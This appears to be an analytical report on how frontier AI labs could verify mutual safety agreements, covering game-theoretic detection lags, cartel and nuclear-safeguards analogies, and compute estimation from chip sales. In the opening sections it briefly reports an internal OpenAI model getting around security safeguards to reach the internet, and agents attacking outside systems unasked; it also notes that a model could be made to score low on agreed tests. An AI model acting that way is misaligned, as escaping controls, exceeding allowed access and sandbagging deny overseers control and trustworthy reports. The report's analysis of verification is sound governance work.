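# Detecting secret defection from safety agreements among competing AI labs

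## What AI labs might agree to, and how a member could break it in secret

The handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are known as frontier labs. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. A lab that slows down alone falls behind, so these companies have looked for ways to slow down together. An agreement would help only if each lab could tell whether the others were keeping it. Defection here means secretly breaking an agreement while others keep it, and verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to what it agreed.

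### The labs' dilemma

Suppose two labs, A and B, are about equally advanced, and each can hold back or race. If both hold back, they keep their places in the market and have more time to make their models safe. If both race, neither gains on the other and both run more risk. If A races while B holds back, A takes the lead and the customers and investors who follow it, which is the worst outcome for B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma when each lab ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: racing alone, mutual restraint, mutual racing, holding back alone. Whatever B does, A then does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint.

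In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits what game theorists call an assurance game, a milder situation in which a lab fears its own uncontrolled models enough to prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only because it suspects that the other lab will. Verification is easier in an assurance game because it only has to reassure each lab that the other is complying, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it must also deter cheating. Outsiders cannot see whether a given lab prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, and that preference may change with the lab's finances, so it seems prudent to plan for the prisoner's dilemma.

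In the textbook version, the players choose once, without seeing each other's choice, whereas labs choose again every week and can react to each other. If B learns that A has gone back to racing, B can do the same, and A's advantage stops growing. A's gain from cheating therefore depends heavily on the detection lag, the time from the start of a breach until others know enough to respond.

Labs sometimes slow down alone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic, the lab that has argued hardest for a slowdown, put off training its next model from November until at least January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones, much shorter than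 the 60 to 90 days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended for the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) linked the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei's own explanation is that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor, and that the wait may get longer. Both explanations could be true.

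### Compute, chips and model runs

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure the size of a training run by the total FLOP it used.

The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in the number format common in training. Training runs get perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 50,000 would take 180 days to do the same.

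Labs also use newer Nvidia chips and chips from other makers, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The conversion is approximate, since chips differ in memory and in how well they work together.

Training creates or improves a model. It usually begins with pre-training, a long run in which the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data, and continues with shorter stages that refine its behaviour. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. The same chips can often do both, which makes it harder to tell from outside what a data centre is for. Labs now also use models to write the code and do some of the research behind the next ones, so a lab can speed up its progress through inference alone.

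### Four kinds of promise

Labs could promise to stop AI development, to limit the compute they use or the abilities of their models, or to work in a certain way. A breach looks different in each case.

| Promise | What a secret breach would consist of | What trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: no training of certain models for a time | Training continues at an undeclared site, or under the name of a permitted project | Busy chips, electricity use, cloud bills, staff who know, and later a model that declared work cannot explain |
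| Compute cap: a limit on chips, or on the FLOP of a training run | The lab hides chips, or under-reports a run or splits it into parts | Chip purchases, rented capacity, electricity use, computer logs |
| Capability cap: a limit on how able a model may be, or how fast ability may rise | The lab keeps a stronger model for its own use, or makes a model score low on the agreed tests | Internal test results, unusually fast research, a sudden jump in released products |
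| Process standard: required tests, safeguards, reviews or waits | The lab skips a step, or completes it only on paper | Missing or altered records, access logs, the accounts of staff |

A total pause would be the simplest agreement to check, since any large training run would break it, but hardly anyone proposes one. If a pause covers only some models, a lab can continue the banned work and describe it as something else, and any dispute would then be about definitions.

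A compute cap has the advantage that chips are physical and expensive, but its effect depends on what it limits. A cap on the number of chips slows a lab down but still lets it complete a run of any size, given enough time. A cap on the FLOP of a single run leaves the chips in place, so a lab could exceed it without buying anything. A monitor who knew exactly how many chips the lab had would still have to find out what the lab had used them for.

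Capability caps come closest to what people worry about. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes a further principle of theirs, that a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive threshold of capability. He adds that they point to perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing evenly among ten. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That is harsh, but evolving limits do need a fixed rule for how they change, or no one can say when a lab has crossed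 one.

The larger problem with a capability cap is that a lab can secretly keep a model that exceeds it inside the company. An unreleased model wouldn't be suspicious in itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite a colleague's report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. If labs routinely hold back models stronger than the ones they sell, their products give outsiders only a lower bound on what they have.

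Process standards leave the least physical evidence. A lab could break a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait by setting its new model to work on research a few days early. This would take no extra chips or secret building, only some inference on a task the rule didn't yet allow. Only staff or people with access to internal logs would be likely to notice.

### What the labs have said and signed

The push for coordination in 2026 came partly from the labs' own employees. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control. They wrote that the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that research do not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and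 Meta AI, and Axios reported Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signers asked for an option to slow down but made no commitments on behalf of their employers, so the statement contains nothing a lab could break. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

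Amodei (2026) went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that every frontier lab take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, and called this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. He also proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, but to nothing else in the plan. Altman said that OpenAI would take evaluators too, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement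 on safety* (ABC News, 2026). In the same week, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported a statement by OpenAI's head of global affairs that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

The nearest thing to an actual agreement followed on 29 September, when President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, set up four layers of control:

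- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and receives their reports

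All of this is a process standard, and the four layers contain no pause and no cap of either sort. They also send the findings to the company's own board, but rivals need to see them too. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and these meetings could in time become a channel for sharing evidence. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the commitments as voluntary. All six companies are American, and Microsoft is not among them.

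At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the last element would let the government block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. This combines a capability cap with a process standard. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants a law because "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it." David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups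 cannot.

None of these documents legally binds one lab to another. Anthropic's 14-day wait, its training delay and its acceptance of evaluators are public commitments that the company can revise. The federal arrangements are also voluntary. The accounting firm EY describes May 2026 agreements under which several developers give a government testing centre access to models before release, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a June order that set up a similar voluntary review. Some US states have passed AI laws, but these are not agreements between labs. As of 2 December 2026, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's September essay, so secret defection from a binding agreement among labs is still a future problem.

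### An early design for labs

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that includes reporting between labs, which the accord's four layers lack. Labs test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to those already on the market and publishes no related research. The other labs are notified and do the same with their own similar models. The developer then contains and studies the model and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be higher than the one that triggered the pause.

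The scheme has four versions, and the main difference for verification is who monitors the labs. If pausing is purely voluntary, no one does, and the scheme relies on public pressure and whistleblowers. Labs could instead sign a contract to monitor one another and collect penalties from any lab that cheats. Or they could all hire the same auditor, who tests every lab's models, warns the other labs if a model fails and decides when work may resume. Finally, a law could have a regulator monitor the labs, with powers to investigate and fine them.

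Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what labs might accept. They doubt that labs would sign a binding contract. Such a contract might also violate competition law, and a lab could pay the penalty and carry on. Mutual inspection has had a lukewarm reception too. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, having labs scrutinize each other was among the least popular measures, averaging 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents from the labs rated it higher, at 1.2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

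Alaga and Schuett don't define the danger thresholds or which models count as "similar", so a lab could keep training and argue that its model falls outside the pause. They expect some developers not to run the tests, since testing takes time and labs benefit from releasing early. A more serious problem for detection is that an auditor can test only the models it knows about, so a model trained in secret would not fail a test or trigger a pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes, and rights for a third party to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. These measures would help against a lab that cheats carelessly or has an uneasy workforce, but they look much weaker against a small, loyal team working at a separate site.

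Most later research on verification is about agreements between states, often the United States and China. Amodei's September plan also covers agreements between governments. ABC News reported that he ranked possible agreements by difficulty, from a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, through shared testing before release, to a speed limit on self-improving AI, which he thought the hardest of these. A government that suspects a breach can use satellites and its intelligence services, and can order companies on its own soil to open their records. A lab has none of these powers over a rival. It can buy the rival's products, read its published accounts and hire its former employees. For anything more, it needs the rival's consent, a third party both accept, or a government willing to act.

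## How fast a breach must be detected to make cheating unprofitable

A lab considering cheating must weigh what it would gain before the others find out against what it would lose afterwards. Game theorists study this trade-off with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. Even a very simple repeated game gives a usable limit on how long detection can take before cheating becomes profitable.

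### The deterrence condition

Suppose a lab earns c each month while everyone holds back, d each month while it cheats undetected, and p each month after the agreement has collapsed and everyone races. In a prisoner's dilemma, d > c > p. The lab values next month's payoff at a fraction δ (delta, the discount factor) of this month's. The detection lag, L, is the number of months from the start of cheating until the other labs' response takes effect, including any time they spend arguing about the evidence.

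Keeping the agreement for ever is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). A cheating lab earns d for L months and p from then on, which is worth [d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L]/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if this is no larger than c/(1 − δ), and that simplifies to:

δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

The left side is the weight the lab gives today to the month when its cheating stops being profitable, and this weight shrinks as the lag grows. The right side is the monthly gain from cheating divided by the monthly drop in income once the other labs respond.

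If c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, the right side is 2/4, or one half, so the lab will cheat if punishment is far enough away that it counts less than half as much as immediate punishment would. With a monthly δ of 0.97, the other labs must detect a breach within about 23 months to make cheating unprofitable, and with a δ of 0.9 they have less than 7 months.

Those two discount factors describe very different labs. At 0.97 a month, a payoff one year away keeps about 69% of its value, and at 0.9 it keeps only 28%. Interest rates alone would not make a company that impatient. A lab also discounts the future because it may run out of money, or because someone may build an AI that ends the contest. If a lab thinks there is a 3% chance each month that one of these will happen, it expects the end in a little under three years on average, and that risk alone lowers δ to 0.97. A 10% monthly chance, with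 the end expected in about ten months, lowers it to 0.9.

Price-fixing cartels offer some evidence that patience helps sustain agreements. Like AI labs in a safety agreement, cartel members promise restraint, and each could gain by secretly undercutting the others. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, analysed more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because high rates make firms less patient. This finding doesn't provide an estimate of δ for an AI lab.

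In an assurance game, where labs prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, c exceeds d and the condition holds at any lag.

The formula assumes that the agreement would last forever if nobody cheated, so a fixed end date weakens the deterrent further. If a pause ends in December and the lag is three months, a lab that starts cheating in October loses nothing, because the pause is over before the others find out. The others can foresee this, so they have a reason to stop complying somewhat earlier, which in turn gives each lab a reason to stop earlier still. To deter cheating during the industry-wide waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has recommended, labs would need to detect a breach within days or a few weeks, or impose a penalty that outlasts the wait.

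### Detection by chance, and the record with cartels

Monitors rarely find a breach after a fixed delay. It is more realistic to suppose that each month of cheating carries a chance q of exposure. The lab earns d that month. With probability q it earns p from then on, and otherwise it faces the same gamble again. Comparing the value of this gamble with c/(1 − δ) gives:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c)/(δ(c − p))

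With the same payoffs, q must be at least 11% a month if δ is 0.9, and about 3% if δ is 0.97. These rates give a 76% and a 31% chance of exposure within a year. At 11% a month, cheating would last nine months on average before exposure, longer than the 6.6 months that the fixed-lag formula allows. The average can be longer because an impatient lab gives most weight to the near future, so even a modest chance of early exposure deters it more than certain exposure later.

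Competition authorities probably don't reach these rates. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated that a US price-fixing conspiracy faced at most a 13% to 17% chance of federal indictment in any given year. They based this on how long conspiracies in Justice Department cases lasted and a statistical model of how such conspiracies begin and end. Their data cover 1961 to 1988, and such estimates are scarce, according to *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, a study published by Spain's competition authority.

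A 17% yearly chance of detection is about 1.5% a month. In the worked example, that would deter only a lab that valued next year's payoff at 83% or more of this year's. Many ordinary companies are that patient, but a lab in a race may not be.

Cheating by a lab could be harder or easier to detect than a cartel. Investigators can compel testimony and seize documents, which a rival lab can't do. But a large training run needs chips and electricity, while a price-fixing conspiracy may consist of a few conversations. An indictment also requires evidence that could stand up in court, and a lab might resume racing on much weaker evidence. That would raise q, but it would also lead to more accusations against labs that had done nothing wrong.

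### When cheating wins a lasting lead

Both formulas assume that a cheating lab, once exposed, receives p, the same payoff as every other lab in an open race. If months of secret work have put it permanently ahead, it will receive a higher payoff, w, which should replace p in both formulas. As w rises towards c, the payoff from complying, the permitted lag shrinks to zero. Once w reaches c, the lab does at least as well after exposure as it would have by complying, so cheating is profitable however patient the lab is.

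Agreed penalties, by contrast, allow more time for detection. Alaga and Schuett's contract between labs, for example, would fine a lab that cheated. A one-off penalty F, paid when the breach is detected, lowers the right side of the fixed-lag condition to (d − c)/((d − p) + (1 − δ)F). The table shows the effect of each change, starting from c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1.

| Case | Longest lag at δ = 0.97 | Longest lag at δ = 0.9 |
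|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 23 months | 6.6 months |
| Cheating pays 10 a month instead of 5 | 8.3 months | 2.4 months |
| Exposed lab pays a penalty of 20 | 27 months | 10.4 months |
| Lead survives in part, so w = 2 | 13 months | 3.8 months |
| Lead survives in full, so w = 3 or more | None | None |

The penalty of 20 equals ten months of the extra income from cheating, but it gives the patient lab's rivals only about four more months to detect a breach. If the cheating lab keeps its lead after detection, they lose far more time than that. Detection must therefore come both within the lag that the formula allows and before the cheating lab's advantage becomes permanent. For a powerful technology, the second deadline may be much earlier.

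Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes a similar point about a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Both sides gain from warning each other if a small lead is temporary, but if a large enough lead brings lasting dominance, the side that expects to be ahead has little reason to accept monitoring. Daley adds that finding a prohibited run after the model has been trained and copied still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning. The finished model is a computer file, and responding at that point cannot undo the training.

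Nobody knows how long a lead would have to be to become permanent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This suggests that the leading American labs have held a lead of roughly that size without it proving decisive so far. The paper also warns that once AI systems do AI research themselves, substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. A lead of a few months could then decide the outcome.

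### What a month of cheating buys

Judging whether a detection lag is tolerable requires estimating how much AI capabilities could advance in that time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

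After t months at this pace, the time horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(t/3.6). It grows by about 21% in one month, a factor of 1.8 in three months, and a factor of 3.2 in six months. The best public models can now manage tasks of about 27 hours, so their successors six months later could manage tasks of about 86 hours. Over the patient lab's 23 months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 80. The payoffs c, d and p are unlikely to stay the same through a change that large, so the longer lags in the table deserve little trust.

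The threefold figure also assumes that the cheating lab keeps improving at the whole industry's pace while the other labs make no progress. A secret project with a fraction of the usual chips would probably progress more slowly. If the agreement only slowed the other labs to half speed, their time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 in the same six months, and the cheating lab's would end up 1.8 times as long as theirs.

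Time horizons have limits as a measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they describe the difficulty of self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, not how long a model can work alone, and AI agents do worse on messier work. Equal multiples of a time horizon are also not necessarily equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. However, the anomaly lies mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, well below the range of current frontier models.

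The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers really take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in the doubling time would make the six-month gain a factor of between 2.9 and 3.6.

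Data on real work pose a more serious challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that the models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. If Naam is right, six months of cheating might triple a lab's test result but help its actual research considerably less.

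The conversion may also understate the danger, because AI is speeding up AI development. METR studied this speedup with unusually deep access to one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so rivals can't check the estimate themselves.

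If the pace of progress doubled again, the time horizon would double every 1.8 months, and a six-month lag would allow a tenfold gain. To hold a cheating lab to a threefold gain, the other labs would have to respond in under three months. An agreement that fixed its inspection schedule in months would therefore weaken each time progress sped up.

### "Effective" verification and its critics

Governments faced a version of this problem during the Cold War. Monitoring could not guarantee finding every hidden missile, so the United States needed a standard for how much uncertainty to accept. Officials first called this standard "adequate verification" and later "effective verification."

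Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, argued that verification should establish that the other side has not exceeded a treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, and should reveal such a violation in time to respond. He was defending the INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range land-based missiles. His address is included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, a file from February 1988. Nitze argued that the ability to meet both requirements would also help deter violations. By this standard, the treaty could still succeed if a small breach with no military significance went undetected.

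Critics objected that detection deters no one unless a response follows. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that the United States had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961, so Moscow had kept the gains without suffering comparable losses. The foundation's *The Verification Issue* cited the SS-25 missile and a radar at Krasnoyarsk as militarily significant examples. Crisis Magazine's *Slings and Arrows* recalled that Fred Iklé, later an aide to Reagan, had asked years before what would come after verification.

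The foundation, a conservative think tank, was campaigning for tougher terms, and its examples both supported and weakened its case. The United States had found the missile and the radar, so verification had worked as Nitze wanted up to the point of response. But the critics were right in terms of the formula, because if nobody responds, the cheating lab keeps earning d and the effective lag never ends.

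Unlike a government, a lab that suspects a rival can go back to racing without anyone's permission. But a rival with a four-month head start would keep that lead. To take it away, someone must halt the rival's project or make it delete the model, which requires an enforceable contract or a government order. A shared auditor could help labs start responding sooner by warning them all at once, but it could not force anyone to stop.

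Daley argues that engineers alone cannot decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections could help distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, but seismologists did not come up with either number. Opponents of a ban could also point to real ways of muffling an explosion, such as setting it off in a large cavern, and insist that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Labs that dislike an AI agreement could make the same argument by citing every imaginable place to hide a training run.

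### The nuclear inspectors' deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons, has put numbers on "significant" and "in time". Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It defines conversion time as how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components, assuming it already has the factories, has tested the process and has built the other parts of the bomb.

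An earlier edition of the IAEA glossary also set timeliness goals, which determined how often inspectors had to check that no significant quantity had gone missing.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in oxides and other unirradiated forms | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
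| Low enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals applied unless inspectors had concluded that a state was free of undeclared nuclear material. In that case the IAEA could accept longer ones, since a state with no secret factory has nowhere to take stolen plutonium. The glossary also separates abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts until they add up to one. Frequent checks guard against abrupt diversion, and a full accounting of the material over a longer period guards against protracted diversion.

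Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that these numbers are badly suited to their purpose. He accepts the conversion time for metal, since he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But at that speed, a one-month detection goal lets a state finish its components before inspectors notice. A month is also too short for diplomacy, because even the paperwork between the agency's staff, its board and the UN Security Council would take longer. Cochran cites earlier work arguing that the significant quantities for direct use in weapons are about eight times too high. He also notes that limited resources and resistance from member states kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals required.

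He also worried about measurement error. A plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel can't account for every gram, and the unexplained difference may reach 0.5% to 1% of what passes through. He calculated that in a large plant, a state could hide a significant quantity inside that difference in about a month.

The experts who set the original values in 1977 offered them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The IAEA still describes the level of deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify, though it expects better detection to deter more. The same caution applies to the formulas above, because nobody has measured their inputs for an AI lab.

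### Deadlines for an AI agreement

An AI agreement would need its own significant quantity, and the right size depends on the agreement's purpose. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) focus on uses of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, which they regard as the scale of frontier development. Scher and colleagues set a far lower threshold because they want to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring above 10^22, and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

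We can convert these limits into training time using the earlier H100 figures. Sixteen H100s at 40% of their peak speed would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. One thousand would reach 10^24 in a month. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a limit doesn't prove that the limit is the right one. Someone must separately show that a model just below it is safe enough.

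Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest breach that matters in an agreement among frontier labs is a secret training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the other labs need 60 days to confirm the evidence and get the run stopped. The run's duration corresponds to the conversion time, so the deadline for detection is that duration minus 60 days.

| What the cheating lab already has | Time it still needs | Latest useful detection |
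|---|---|---|
| A finished model above the limit | Days, to set it to work on research | Before the model is finished |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents, installed and running | 90 days | Day 30 |
| 50,000 H100-equivalents, installed and running | 180 days | Day 120 |
| 20,000 H100-equivalents, installed and running | 450 days | Day 390 |

A lab that still had to buy chips and build a site would need longer, giving others more time to notice. The most dangerous case is a lab that already has everything in place and only has to change what its chips are doing. Such a lab is like a state that already has plutonium metal and a finished workshop.

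These deadlines will also shorten over time, unlike the nuclear ones, which rest on the amount of plutonium that physics requires for a bomb. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that compute halved, the lab with 50,000 chips would finish in 90 days, and the deadline for catching it would move from day 120 to day 30. An agreement would have to revise its significant quantity regularly, and the labs could disagree over each revision.

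Some breaches have hardly any conversion time. A breach of Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, would be complete within two weeks. Monthly inspections could reveal it afterwards, but preventing it would require either an observer who could see the lab's internal activity almost as it occurred or a penalty large enough to deter a lab that expected to be caught late.

For large training runs, the deadlines limit how far off an estimate of a rival's chip count can be. If a lab owns a million H100-equivalents and outsiders can count them to within 1%, it could hide 10,000, which would take about 900 days to complete the run in the table. If outsiders can count them only to within 10%, the lab could hide 100,000, and outsiders would have 30 days to find them. Even 10,000 would be too many under Scher and colleagues' much stricter limit, because they could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days.

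## Estimating a rival's computing power from chip sales, cloud contracts and accounts

A lab can estimate how many chips a rival has without the rival's help. A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of them report their revenue to investors every quarter. Labs and cloud companies have also had to disclose some of their largest contracts. An analyst can use these records to estimate how many chips exist, who bought them and who rents them, then convert the result into H100-equivalents and subtract the chips not used for frontier AI. The research group Epoch AI publishes such estimates with its data and code, so a lab or an independent monitor could repeat the work. A government could also require suppliers to hand over their order books.

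### Chips made and sold

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. It rarely discloses how many it sells, but it reports its revenue from them. In November 2026 it announced quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% on a year earlier.

To turn revenue into chips, Epoch AI first subtracts networking equipment, which has made up 15% to 20% of the total in recent years, and a small amount of software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, guided by what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by an average price. Nvidia doesn't publish most of its prices, so Epoch AI takes them from press reports, analysts and estimates of what each chip costs to make. The result depends heavily on these prices. If 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from chips, Nvidia sold about 2.2 million at an average price of $40,000, or about 1.7 million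 at $50,000.

Nvidia occasionally discloses figures that can be used to check outside estimates of its chip sales. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put total shipments outside China at 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, which is reasonable for a model that relies on second-hand prices. But a Blackwell chip in the most common type of server equals about 2.5 H100s, so the shortfall of 460,000 chips is equivalent to more than a million H100s, roughly as many as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

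Chips that cloud companies design for themselves are harder to count. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so an analyst must estimate how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from custom chips, how much of that comes from Google, and what Broadcom charges per chip. Outside estimates of the price of one recent TPU range from $8,000 to $13,000. Epoch AI first estimated the total number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, mainly from evidence about two large data centres, but Amazon then disclosed that it was 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore reports the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in its Trainium estimates. Estimates for the Chinese company Huawei differ even more. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected about 200,000 Huawei Ascend chips and the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000, although the lower figure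 may cover only chips made entirely in China.

These estimates assume that the companies' accounts are accurate. In November 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reported that US securities regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. The inquiry was at an early stage, its precise focus was unclear, and it could end without charges. Any error in Nvidia's reported revenue would affect every later step of the estimate, though it would have to be large to matter as much as the uncertainty over prices.

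### From buyers to users

The largest chip buyers are hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest networks of data centres. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) splits Nvidia's latest data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises.

Epoch AI divides the hyperscalers' part among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. It starts from financial analysts' estimates and compares some of them with the companies' total capital spending. For example, analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI thought that unlikely, so it raised the share to about 13%. The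 adjustment is reasonable, but it shows that assigning chips even to the best-documented buyers takes a lot of judgment.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, the five hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute. A monitor can follow five buyers fairly closely, but the remaining buyers are far more numerous, and Nvidia's revenue from them grew by 195% in a year, much faster than its total data-centre revenue.

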